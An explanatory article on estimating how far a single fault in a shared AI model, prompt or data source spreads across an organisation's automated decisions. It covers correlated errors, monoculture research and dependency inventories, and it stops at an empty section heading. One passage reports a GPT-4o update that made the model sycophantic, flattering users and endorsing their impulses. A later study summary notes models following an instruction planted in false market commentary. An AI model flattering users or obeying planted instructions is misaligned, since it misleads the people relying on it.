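# Blast-radius analysis for AI-driven decisions: when shared errors justify independent reasoning

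## What blast radius and shared error mean

Blast-radius analysis is a way to estimate how much harm a single fault could do across all of an organisation's automated decisions, and to use that estimate to choose which decisions need a second check whose reasoning is independent of the first. The method has no standard form. It draws on reliability engineering, the study of investment portfolio risk, research on what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, and recent measurements of how language models fail.

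A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text and writes text in response to written instructions (the prompt). One model can read invoices, answer customers and review contracts, because only the prompt and attached documents change between jobs. The first use takes a lot of work, because somebody has to negotiate the contract, get through the security review and connect the model to company records. Later uses take little more than writing a new prompt, so teams add them one at a time, and each team tests its own. A single model can end up running much of the back office without anyone having decided that it should. Something similar has happened across whole economies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, applications in healthcare, finance and education rely on a small number of models, and a fault in one model can spread to every application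 that depends on it.

In this invented example, a company uses one language model to approve 10,000 supplier invoices a month. The invoices average €2,000 each, so the company pays out €20 million a month on the model's approval. The same model answers 50,000 routine customer emails a month and, as a control, checks a sample of the invoices it approved.

### Why separate accuracy tests miss joint failure

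Suppose two procedures each judge the same 1,000 test cases, and each gets 980 right. If their errors are independent, the expected number of cases that both get wrong is 0.4 (2% of 2% of 1,000), and the second procedure is an excellent check on the first. If they always get the same cases wrong, the number is 20, and the second procedure is worthless as a check. Both test reports show 98% accuracy in either situation.

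Errors are correlated when they occur on the same cases or at the same time more often than they would by chance. The error correlation, written ρ, is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always coincide.

Engineers who build computer systems out of duplicate parts have long had to deal with shared failures. AWS's *Reliability Pillar* (2019), guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the example of two components that each run 99.9% of the time, so each is down for about 8 hours and 45 minutes a year. Multiplying the two failure rates suggests that both should be down together for only about half a minute a year. AWS adds that this calculation is valid only if the components operate independently. A flood that reached both, for example, would invalidate the estimate. AWS therefore places its data-centre zones far apart and gives each its own power supply.

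Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, make the same point about decision rules learned from data. Accuracy guarantees usually describe one rule at a time, but someone who applies to several lenders cares about the chance that all their rules are wrong at once, which Cohen and colleagues call the conjunctive error. They trace some of these errors to randomness in the learning procedure, and a fresh run has a fair prospect of getting the case right. Others come from the data. If a rare kind of qualified applicant is missing from the training data that all the rules share, every rule may reject such applicants, and rerunning the procedure on the same data will not help much.

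The proofs concern yes-or-no classification, not language models, but the division fits the company's sample check well. Asking the model about an invoice a second time may catch a random error. It is much less likely to catch a forged line that the model classified as genuine the first time, so the checker is most likely to fail on the same invoices as the approver.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar account of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by acting through other software. Agents that run on one model tend to share blind spots, which leaves them less able to correct one another. The framework cites a study in which Barrak examined a chain of three agents, one to plan, one to execute and one to criticise. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the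 errors that reached them. (Errors can run down such a chain whatever models it contains, so the study is better evidence of weak checking than of the harm from sharing a model.)

The company's first two uses handle invoices and emails separately, so they cannot err on the same case, but they can still go wrong in the same week. If the model's supplier released a new version that misread dates, the company would pay some invoices too early and give some customers the wrong delivery day. Each team would see its own accuracy dip and look for the cause in its own prompt.

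### Faults, and the decisions they reach

A decision class is a group of automated decisions of the same kind made by the same procedure. The company's three classes are invoice approvals, email replies and sample checks. A common-cause fault is a single fault in a model, prompt, data source or rule that makes several decisions or checks fail together. It may affect only one class, as a badly worded line in the invoice prompt would, or all three, as the date-reading defect could.

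Correlated errors are a pattern an auditor would find in the records, and a common-cause fault is one possible explanation. Another is that some cases are hard. Two different models and a clerk might all misread a blurred scan, even though they share no defect. Fixing a prompt would not help in that case; someone would have to get a better copy.

The same problems occur in systems without AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews six well-known failures in which no system inferred or generated anything. In the Boeing 737 MAX, the flight-control software MCAS read only one sensor, so every command it issued depended on that sensor's unverified readings. At the trading firm Knight, servers traded on a stale configuration. For both old and new systems, the book recommends "no consequential action on a single unverified input". That is sensible, but a rule for 60,000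 decisions a month would also need to specify which decisions are consequential and what counts as verification.

### Where "blast radius" comes from

"Blast radius" originally meant the distance from an explosion within which the blast does damage. Cloud engineers borrowed the term, and use it in chaos engineering, where they deliberately break parts of a running system to find out whether the rest keeps working. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last updated in 2019, includes the rule *Minimize Blast Radius*, which requires whoever runs an experiment to limit the harm it causes. In *Chapter 7. Minimize Blast Radius*, from an O'Reilly book on chaos engineering, engineers recall experiments that were meant for a small percentage of users but spread to more of them, so the team had to make an emergency stop.

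*Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Tang, 2024) describes shrinking the radius in space, by isolating parts of the system from each other, and in time, by recovering quickly. The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List* recommends replacing the term "blast radius" because it comes from warfare and translates badly.

Applied to decisions, it has no standard definition. The sense used here is the total harm one fault can do across all the decisions it reaches before somebody finds and stops it. Others draw the line elsewhere:

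- Proctor, in *Blast Radius Is the Risk Dimension Your AI Governance Is Missing*, starts from a single wrong decision and takes in the scope, cost and reversibility of its consequences. Proctor, a consultant, rates whole classes of decisions this way, with four questions about reversibility, spread, speed of detection and concentration.
- Entrust's *Why Agentic AI Expands Blast Radius and How Identity Limits It* (2026), from a security vendor, has the damage from one bad decision or one stolen credential in view, and how far it can spread before anyone notices.
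- *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) keeps the term for exposure alone, meaning the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's reach. Expected harm is then roughly the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times the blast radius.

The size of the blast radius depends on the definition. Under the exposure definition, a fault in the company's approvals has a blast radius of €20 million for every month it runs, even if most of the invoices are genuine and the company could recover most of the money paid on the rest. The total-harm definition counts only the losses and the cost of recovering the money. Putting a total-harm figure into the three-part formula counts severity twice.

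### Containment and deliberate diversity

An organisation can respond to a large blast radius in two ways. Containment limits the harm a fault can do through caps, delays, staged release or faster detection, without adding a second method. Deliberate diversity means using different methods or evidence so that checks do not fail together.

AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* describes a way to contain failures, modeled on the bulkheads that keep a hull breach from flooding a whole ship. Engineers split a service into isolated copies, called cells, and each handles a share of the requests. With ten cells, a failure in one leaves 90% of requests unaffected.

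This works for a fault that begins in one cell. If the company divided its suppliers among ten cells and ran the same model with the same prompt in each, a defect in the model would be in all ten from the first day. The cells would help only if the company installed each new version in one cell and waited before moving on to the next, as AWS recommends.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested limits, from an isolated process at the centre to a spending cap near the edge, each bounding the damage that one action can do. Tighter limits also reduce what the agent can do, and a cap does not make the decisions beneath it more accurate. A limit on daily payments would cap the company's daily losses, but the model would keep approving bad invoices up to that limit.

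Diversity is meant to make shared errors less likely. For example, the company could use something other than the model to compare each invoice with the purchase order and delivery record. Buying a second language model from another supplier would be easier, but it may add less diversity than expected. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

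### The monoculture argument

Researchers call heavy reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even without a sudden failure. In their model, two firms rank the same job candidates and take turns, in random order, hiring the best one still available on their list. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list. If both use it, the second firm to hire gets the runner-up on that list, whereas a separate evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates independently. The result requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, the top name on either list must be better,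 on average, than the second name on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better, on average, when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to adopt whatever the other does, even though the two firms' hires are worse in total than if both had kept their human evaluators.

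The loss from sharing an algorithm depends on the case. In one example with three candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. They also constructed cases in which the best attainable total was positive but the total under the shared algorithm was negative, and they identified one standard model of ranking in which sharing makes no difference.

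Raghavan has since argued against the stronger versions of the worry. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one whether firms share an algorithm or not. They are most persuaded by the objection that a single algorithm wastes the information that several different ones would pool, though in principle the several could be combined into one. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved a limit on the loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

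All of this concerns many firms choosing from one pool of candidates. Within a single company, no rival picks first, so the two-firm paradox mostly does not apply. Part of the defence of monoculture does not apply either, because the number of bad invoices that a faulty model can approve is not fixed. The narrower finding still applies: a procedure's accuracy in one use does not determine how well it works when everyone uses it. So does one argument for monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that problems may be easier to detect and remove when every outcome traces back to one algorithm, as it would in a company with one model.

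### Which of the three uses needs an independent check?

Ranking by volume would put the emails first, while ranking by money would put the invoices first. In Proctor's experience, companies guard work that looks clever, such as pricing analysis, and let routine payments through with little scrutiny. That is a consultant's impression, not a measurement, but it describes the invoice queue fairly well. The sample check makes no payments, and a wrong verdict from it costs nothing directly. But the company relies on it to find faults in the approvals, so when it fails along with them, it lengthens the time to detection, the interval between a fault's first wrong decision and its discovery.

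Answering the question takes five steps:

1. **Trace** the models, prompts, data sources and rules behind each decision class, and mark whatever appears more than once.
2. **Estimate** how far a fault in each of those would spread, and what it would cost, before somebody stopped it.
3. **Measure** how often the present procedure and a proposed check fail on the same cases.
4. **Decide** whether the check would prevent more harm than it causes, counting its running cost and its false stops (correct decisions that it wrongly blocks or delays), and whether containment would do the job for less.
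5. **Build** the check out of something the fault does not reach. That might be separate evidence, a different threshold for acting, a classifier (a model trained on labelled examples to sort cases into fixed categories), a veto rule that can block a payment but never approve one, or a person.

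## When simultaneous errors cost more than scattered ones

Sharing a model does not by itself raise an organisation's expected loss. Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and every error costs €500. It should expect 10 errors and a loss of €5,000, whether the errors are unrelated or always happen together. The average of a total is the sum of the averages of its parts, no matter how the parts are related. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the same rule to false alerts. If every error cost a fixed amount, an organisation that cared only about its average loss could ignore ρ.

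### How correlation widens the spread

Correlation between errors changes how far the number of errors strays from its average. Suppose each of n decisions is wrong with probability p, and every pair of decisions has error correlation ρ. If a wrong decision scores 1 and a right one scores 0, the number of errors, N, is the sum of the scores.

Each score has a variance (its average squared distance from its mean) of p(1−p). Two scores also have a covariance, which measures how much they move together, and by the definition of correlation it is ρp(1−p). The variance of a sum is the variances of all the parts plus the covariances of all the ordered pairs. With n decisions there are n(n−1) ordered pairs, so

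Var(N) = np(1−p) + n(n−1)ρp(1−p) = np(1−p)(1 + (n−1)ρ).

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, roughly measures how far a typical result lies from the average. For 1,000 decisions with a 1% error rate, it is about 3 errors at ρ = 0, 32 at ρ = 0.1 and 99 at ρ = 1. At ρ = 1, a batch has no errors 99% of the time and 1,000 errors the other 1%.

Because ρ is multiplied by n−1, a correlation that seems negligible for two decisions can account for most of the variance in a large batch. At ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 10, more than three times its value for independent errors.

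### When later errors cost more

Now suppose the company's staff can quickly correct the first 50 errors in a batch, at €500 each. Any further errors have to wait. By the time someone gets to them, the money has gone or a supplier has stopped delivering, and each one costs €5,000.

If errors are independent, a batch of 1,000 decisions almost never has more than 50, and the expected loss is about €5,000. If errors are fully shared, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 decisions are wrong. The first 50 errors would then cost €500 each and the other 950 would cost €5,000 each, for a total of €4,775,000, so the expected loss is €47,750. The error rate is the same in both cases, so removing the correlation could save at most €42,750 per batch, before subtracting the cost of running a check.

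For correlations in between, the variance alone does not determine the expected loss, so the middle row of the table uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model in which the error rate varies from batch to batch and errors within a batch are independent given that rate.

| ρ | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 50 errors | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | practically zero | about €5,000 |
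| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | about 6% | about €22,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 1% | €47,750 |

When errors are independent, almost every batch has a few, but when they are correlated at ρ = 0.1, about 65% of batches have none. A manager who looked at three or four batches would probably prefer the correlated procedure.

Costs can also grow more slowly than the number of errors, and then correlation saves money. If the model gave 1,000 customers the same wrong delivery day, one corrected message to all of them might be enough. A thousand unrelated mistakes would take far more work to sort out.

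### Three conditions that make correlation costly

Simultaneous errors do more harm than scattered ones when the organisation can repair only a limited number of errors at a time, when decisions share an error and so no disagreement between them reveals it, and when checks fail together with the decisions they check.

The €5,000 errors illustrate limited repair capacity. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, built the same limit into a simulation of AI agents that handle customer sessions. Reviewers stop 90% of the harmful actions they examine, but they can examine only a limited number, so their coverage drops when many actions need review at once. In their model, risk therefore grows faster than the deployment once reviewers have no spare capacity.

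Nagaraj and Lee also simulated an attack that makes harmful actions more likely, recovery harder and the reach of each action wider, all at once. Multiplying the average values of these three factors gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated loss averaged $1,775. The attack occurred in 3% of all sessions and in 98% of the worst 1%. So when errors tend to occur when they are most expensive, even the average loss goes up. The parameters were illustrative and the model assumed that the three factors rise together, so the factor of two is not an estimate for any real company.

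The harm from losing disagreement is harder to quantify. If the company's model paid one invoice and rejected a near-identical one the next day, somebody would probably ask why. If it wrongly paid both, the records would look consistent and the error would take longer to detect.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that ran many models on the same application. During a migration task, the team tried a second model because of cost, and its disagreement with the baseline model on one item led them to the first wrong translation that had passed as correct. The paper treats disagreement as a strong reason to look again and agreement as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and default habits.

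*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how many errors a test would miss if it looked only for disagreement between models. Four models from different families answered 198 graduate-level science questions. On six, all four gave the same answer and the answer key marked it wrong. Two of the six were grading mistakes. The other four, 2% of the questions, were real errors with a shared cause. In one, all the models gave the energy of a reaction per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. There were no such errors on 530 mathematics problems, so the problem was small in this experiment. But a fraudster who found an invoice format that fooled every model could use it repeatedly.

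The third condition, a check that fails with the thing it checks, depends on how often both are wrong about the same case. If both have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, that probability is p² + ρp(1−p). For the two procedures with 98% accuracy, a ρ of 0.1, which most people would call weak, raises the expected number of shared errors in 1,000 cases from 0.4 to about 2.4, roughly a sixfold increase.

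ρ can be moderate even when a check never works. *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes* (2026) gives the highest correlation that two yes-or-no outcomes can reach, which is below 1 when their rates differ. If an approver is wrong on 1% of cases and a checker on 5%, ρ is only 0.44 even when the checker misses every one of the approver's errors. Someone who read 0.44 as "less than half shared" would keep a check that catches none of the approver's errors.

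Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Correlated errors do not explain that whole shortfall, since including weak models can be enough to make a vote less accurate than the best model. Identical errors are also more likely on a multiple-choice question with one tempting wrong option than in open-ended work.

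*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge other models' output, a setup closer to the company's sample check. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider, and more accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors.

### When correlation helps

Some procedures fail if any one of their steps fails. To pay an invoice correctly, the company's model has to read the supplier, the amount and the bank account, and a mistake in any of them makes the payment wrong. If blurred scans cause most of the mistakes, the model may misread all three on the same invoice. Fewer payments then go wrong than if the same number of misreadings were scattered across invoices.

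In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) proved a general version of this and called it dependence duality. When failures are positively associated, the chance that at least one step fails is no higher than under independence, and the chance that all steps fail is no lower. Correlation therefore helps a chain in which every step must succeed, but hurts a set of backups in which one success is enough.

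Li gives an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time:

| | Independent steps | Steps with ρ of about 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 9.75% | 8.33% |
| Both fail | 0.25% | 1.67% |

Correlated errors make the chain fail 15% less often but make the backup fail almost seven times as often. Both figures are calculated from a measured correlation; Li did not run the two steps as backups for each other.

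Li measured the correlation between failures in a two-step security system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Li tested six open models on two datasets and counted a step as failing when the set of labels it returned did not include the true one. The average correlation was 0.30, but it was close to zero on one dataset and much higher on the other. Using different models for the two steps made no material difference, so Li attributes the correlation to cases that are hard for any model.

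With three or more steps, the theorem requires association, which is a stricter condition than positive correlation between every pair. Under association, any two quantities that can only rise as more steps fail must never be negatively correlated. Li constructed two sets of three steps in which each step fails half the time and each pair has a correlation of 0.08. The chance of at least one failure is 73% in one set and 96% in the other, compared with 87.5% for independent steps. Nobody could tell from the pairwise figures, which are identical, whether correlation was lowering or raising that chance.

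The effect can be much larger in a long chain. Suppose a bank rejects a whole file of 1,000 payments if one entry is wrong. At a 1% error rate, independent errors would spoil practically every file, while fully shared errors would spoil one file in a hundred. Before treating ρ as a danger, the company has to know whether one error is enough to cause the harm. A bad invoice gets through only if both the approver and its sample check fail, and correlation makes that more likely.

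### A simulated organisation

*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) uses the same variance formula to examine what happens when an organisation's staff all rely on one AI system. It is a student essay for a prize that the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies runs with McKinsey; the centre's page *Winners of the Cambridge-McKinsey Risk Prize* lists another entry as the 2026 winner. Hatmi describes the simulation as a stress test rather than a forecast.

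The simulated organisation has 200 employees with a range of skills and ways of thinking. Some follow the AI more readily than others, and those who think alike also tend to make similar errors on their own. Hatmi combined their errors with a model banks use for loans that default together. Conditions are normal in 92% of quarters and in crisis in the other 8%. In a crisis, the AI becomes reliable on fewer tasks just as an outside shock hits the organisation. Hatmi took the 8% from rates of catastrophic failure in IT projects.

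Compared with the same organisation without AI, average errors fell by 38%, but the 99th-percentile quarterly loss, which only one quarter in a hundred exceeds, rose by 56%. Apparent productivity rose by 54%, so a manager who saw only ordinary quarters would have good reason to think AI had improved results.

The result depends heavily on the crisis assumption. If 8% of quarters are crises and every crisis quarter is worse than every normal one, the worst 1% must all be crises. The 56% therefore measures how badly the organisation does when its AI fails at the worst possible time. The simulation is no evidence that the two events coincide in real companies, or that they do so 8% of the time.

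Hatmi then compared several remedies. One is to use different AI providers at different layers of the organisation, such as operations and quality review. (Buying from several vendors for one central process leaves the common error in place.) Another is to show staff warnings, which they may ignore. A more demanding remedy requires them to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. The percentages have different bases:

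| Result | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors, unmanaged AI | −38% | no AI |
| 99th-percentile quarterly loss, unmanaged AI | +56% | no AI |
| The same loss, adjusted for higher output | +94% | no AI |
| Tail risk with several providers | −13.5% to −15% | unmanaged AI |
| Tail risk with optional warnings | −19.2% | unmanaged AI |
| Tail risk with own judgment first | −36% | unmanaged AI |
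| Output-adjusted loss with own judgment first | +39% | no AI |

Staff with AI get through more work, so adjusting for output multiplies the loss by 1.25. That turns a 56% rise into a rise of about 94%.

The ranking of the remedies is easier to accept than the size of the differences between them, because the reported cuts don't share a clear base. Hatmi describes the 15% both as a cut in worst-case exposure and as a cut in the "tail risk premium", meaning the excess over the no-AI level. If that excess is 94 points, 15% of it is 14 points, whereas 15% of the whole exposure is 29 points. The fall from 94% to 39% above the no-AI level is a 28% cut in the output-adjusted loss and a 59% cut in the excess. Neither equals 36%, so that figure must have another base.

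Recording a judgment first also lowers the output multiplier from 1.25 to 1.10. The remedy works least well in organisations whose staff are less accurate than the AI, because it replaces the AI's judgment with a less accurate one. Unmanaged use does the most damage where staff are more accurate than the AI on tasks outside its competence. There, average errors rise by 23% and the output-adjusted worst case rises by 192%.

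Hatmi acknowledges that the evidence linking diverse thinking to less correlated errors comes from laboratory experiments, and that the simulation assumes conformity is always harmful, even though some research has found that social influence can make groups more accurate. Hatmi still concludes that the simulation understates the risk. That does not follow, because allowing for useful influence could reduce the estimated losses. The company's invoice approvals are also a different case, because no employee decides whether to defer to the AI model, and the model's errors are shared from the start.

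### The floor under diversification

Investors reduce risk by holding many assets whose losses do not coincide, and an organisation might hope to do the same by using many decisions or many models. The variance formula shows how far this can go. Dividing the number of errors by n gives the share of decisions that are wrong, and the variance of that share is

p(1−p)(ρ + (1−ρ)/n).

As the number of decisions n grows, the part of the variance divided by n approaches zero, but ρp(1−p) remains. With an error rate p of 1% and a correlation ρ of 0.1 between errors, the share of wrong decisions has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points even when the company makes a very large number of decisions.

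In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked for this floor in language models acting as investors. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in recent trends, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that responded to this gap, then compared the remainder across all 21 pairs of models.

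The leftover part of a single model's trades had a variance of 0.021. Averaging any number of models with the same correlation could not bring this below 0.010, so diversification could remove only about half of it. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The evidence for the link with capability is weaker than 21 pairs suggests, because the pairs all come from the same seven models. The leftover part is also not always a mistake, since it includes reasonable responses to things like a trader's remaining cash.

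Ross and colleagues then ran a simulated market to test whether acting alike did harm. Prices moved with orders from language-model traders and "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. When the models had sound information, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as the models' share of the market rose, because they all pushed prices in the right direction.

The benefit vanished when every model received the same false commentary that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market with only language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in one with only noise traders. All the models had always traded in the right direction when the commentary was neutral, but with the false commentary Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so just 42% of the time. The false commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the models were partly following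 bad instructions rather than misjudging independently. The market had a single asset, and because each run used only one family of models, the experiment did not test whether a mixture would have done better.

Two other studies point to a similar floor when many agents share one model. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a single agent needs a buffer of $2,245 against recoverable losses at the 99% level. With 256 agents, the buffer falls to $153 each if they are independent, but only to $782 each if they share one model. The expected loss is $59 per agent. The parameters are illustrative, as in their attack scenario.

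The other study, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), measured the correlation directly by having copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers was correct. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, and all ten copies were right or all ten were wrong on an unusually large number of questions. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%, and the ten agents were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with between 5 and 40 agents did about equally well. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike than they would be on invoices.

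Mixing model families can help, and in Begin and colleagues' tests it lowered the correlation to about 0.40. But Ross and colleagues distinguish correlation that comes from a model family from correlation that comes from information all the agents share, and mixing families removes only the first kind. If a forged delivery record led to an error by the company's model, a second model from another supplier would still be using the same record.

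## Tracing what automated decisions have in common

To find what automated decisions have in common, someone has to write down everything each kind of decision depends on and compare the entries. A list of the company's AI suppliers would not show, for example, that two models read the same delivery record.

The result is a dependency inventory. For each decision class, it records:

- the model family and exact version
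- the provider, and the service through which the organisation reaches the model
- the prompt, and any policy text the model has to apply
- the retrieval source, meaning the files or database where the model looks things up
- the upstream data that feeds the decision
- the tools, meaning other software that the model uses to read documents or take actions
- the person or system that can override the decision

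Whoever compiles the inventory then marks every item that appears under more than one class. A common-cause fault could start at any of the marked items. For the company, with illustrative entries, it might look like this:

| Item | Invoice approvals | Email replies | Sample checks | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The company's model, latest version | The same | The same | All three |
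| Provider | The model's supplier | The same | The same | All three |
| Prompt | Invoice prompt | Email prompt | Checking prompt | None |
| Policy text | Payment policy | Returns policy | Payment policy | Approvals and checks |
| Retrieval source | Supplier file | Order and delivery records | Supplier file | Approvals and checks |
| Upstream data | Scanned invoices | Customers' messages | The same scans | Approvals and checks |
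| Tools that read documents | Text-reading software | Unknown | The same text-reading software | All three, until someone finds out |
| Who can override | Head of payments | Head of customer service | Head of payments | Approvals and checks |

The emails share little with the invoice approvals beyond the model and its supplier. The sample check has its own prompt but shares everything else with the approvals it is supposed to check. Moving the check to another supplier's model would help, but it would still share five items with the approvals. For example, if a fraudster got a false bank account into the supplier file, the new model would compare the invoice with the false account and find a match.

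Design documents are a poor source for these entries because teams later change prompts and add tools. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* recommends being able to trace which model, prompt, retrieval source and tool call produced an action. With logs that detailed, the company could take a few dozen recent decisions from each class and list what each used.

Most items depend on something else. The supplier file might be a nightly copy of a table in the accounting system, which staff update from suppliers' emails. Everything also depends on the electricity supply, so the tracing has to stop somewhere. A workable rule is to keep tracing back as long as an error at that point could change a decision without anyone downstream noticing. The inventory should therefore include the suppliers' emails but not the electricity supply, because people would notice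 a power cut.

### One model behind several vendors

Suppose the company bought an invoice-screening product from one vendor and a customer-service product from another, and both vendors used the same language model. A fault in the model would reach both products, even though they came from separate firms. Many AI systems share language models, training data, cloud services and data centres, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), which covers a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial.

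The answer can also change after the company has asked. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* notes that a vendor can switch underlying models, or add AI to a product that had none, under a contract that predates the change. The article summarises the law firm Polsinelli's advice that banks identify the models and providers behind each product and write contracts that require vendors to give notice of material changes.

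Some vendors will not disclose what their systems depend on. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) treats any unknown dependency as shared, and the same rule makes sense for the inventory. A company that wrongly marks an item as shared may add a check it did not need, but if it wrongly marks the item as separate, it will rely on a check that fails along with the decisions it covers, and it probably won't find out until a loss occurs.

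The rule stops being useful when nobody can find out the answer for any supplier, and training data is the main example. If suppliers do not fully disclose their training data, the company has to mark every pair of language models as sharing it. That assumption is reasonable, since models from different providers often pick the same wrong answers, but it doesn't help the company choose between two candidates for a second model. To choose, the company would have to test how often each candidate fails on the same cases as the first model.

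### When the provider changes the model

The model's version is the entry most likely to go out of date without anyone at the company doing anything. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that its pre-release tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The model kept the name GPT-4o throughout, so an inventory that recorded only the name would not have shown the change.

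Answers can also get worse when the model has not changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* describes three such faults from August and September 2025. In one, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer documents. This affected 0.8% of requests to that model at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

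Anthropic's own tests missed the drop in quality, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users complained, but the three faults overlapped and had different symptoms, so the complaints were hard to reconcile. Customers who reached Claude Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud were much less exposed to the routing fault, which affected at most 0.18% of requests there. The inventory should therefore record both the firm that made a model and the service through which the organisation reaches it.

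Some providers let customers stay on a dated version of a model. That would protect the company from an update like OpenAI's, though not from a fault in the provider's servers. To detect such a fault, the company could run the same set of old invoices and emails through the model every day and compare the answers with the previous day's. One team should do this for all three decision classes, so that it can recognise a common cause.

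### Concentration and correlation

If the model's provider had an outage, the company would stop approving invoices and answering emails. Staff would notice within minutes and could work through the queue by hand. If the model kept running but misread dates, the company would keep sending payments and replies, and nothing would look wrong until a supplier or customer complained.

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen make a similar distinction in their report *The AI Resilience Challenge*, published on 23 November 2026. According to *AI Resilience* (2026), the university's notice announcing the report, AI systems that look independent can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across several businesses and whole industries. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the two ways losses spread. Concentration means organisations rely on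 a common provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption hits them all. Correlation means apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic, even without a common provider or an outage.

These definitions leave a shared model in an awkward place. It counts as concentration because two systems depend on one thing, but if it misreads dates in both, the failure looks like correlation. For a company deciding what to do, it is simpler to go by the symptom: concentration is when a shared supplier stops working, and correlation is when systems keep running and err alike. (This is a looser use of the word than the error correlation ρ, which is a number that has to come from test cases.)

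A second supplier protects well against an outage if the two don't run on the same cloud, but it may help much less with shared errors. Buying from several suppliers can therefore make managers feel safer than they are. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* presents this as the main warning of the Zurich report.

Cueto mentions the report's example of a shared dependency, the global IT outage of 2024, when a faulty update to security software disabled about 8.5 million devices. The outage didn't directly involve AI, and people could notice it without an inventory. When errors are correlated, there may be no single breakdown that makes the connection obvious. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) explains that the pattern may emerge only through claims, complaints, regulatory action or lawsuits at organisations that seem unrelated. Inside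 one company, the equivalent would be a few odd complaints to the payments team and a few more to customer service in the same week.

The report draws on 50 interviews from July to September 2026, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside specialists. According to Moneycab, the university did the study on Zurich's behalf. Such interviews are a reasonable way to learn what worries an insurer about its portfolio, but they cannot establish how often separate AI systems fail together. The measurements of language models are better evidence for that.

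Zurich advises organisations to start by mapping their AI use and their dependencies beyond direct suppliers, as the inventory does. It also recommends testing whether they can keep critical work going, override AI decisions or switch to an alternative during a disruption. Those tests suit outages, but they would help less with the date-reading fault, because the company would have no reason to switch until somebody noticed that the dates were wrong.

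### What US bank supervisors ask for

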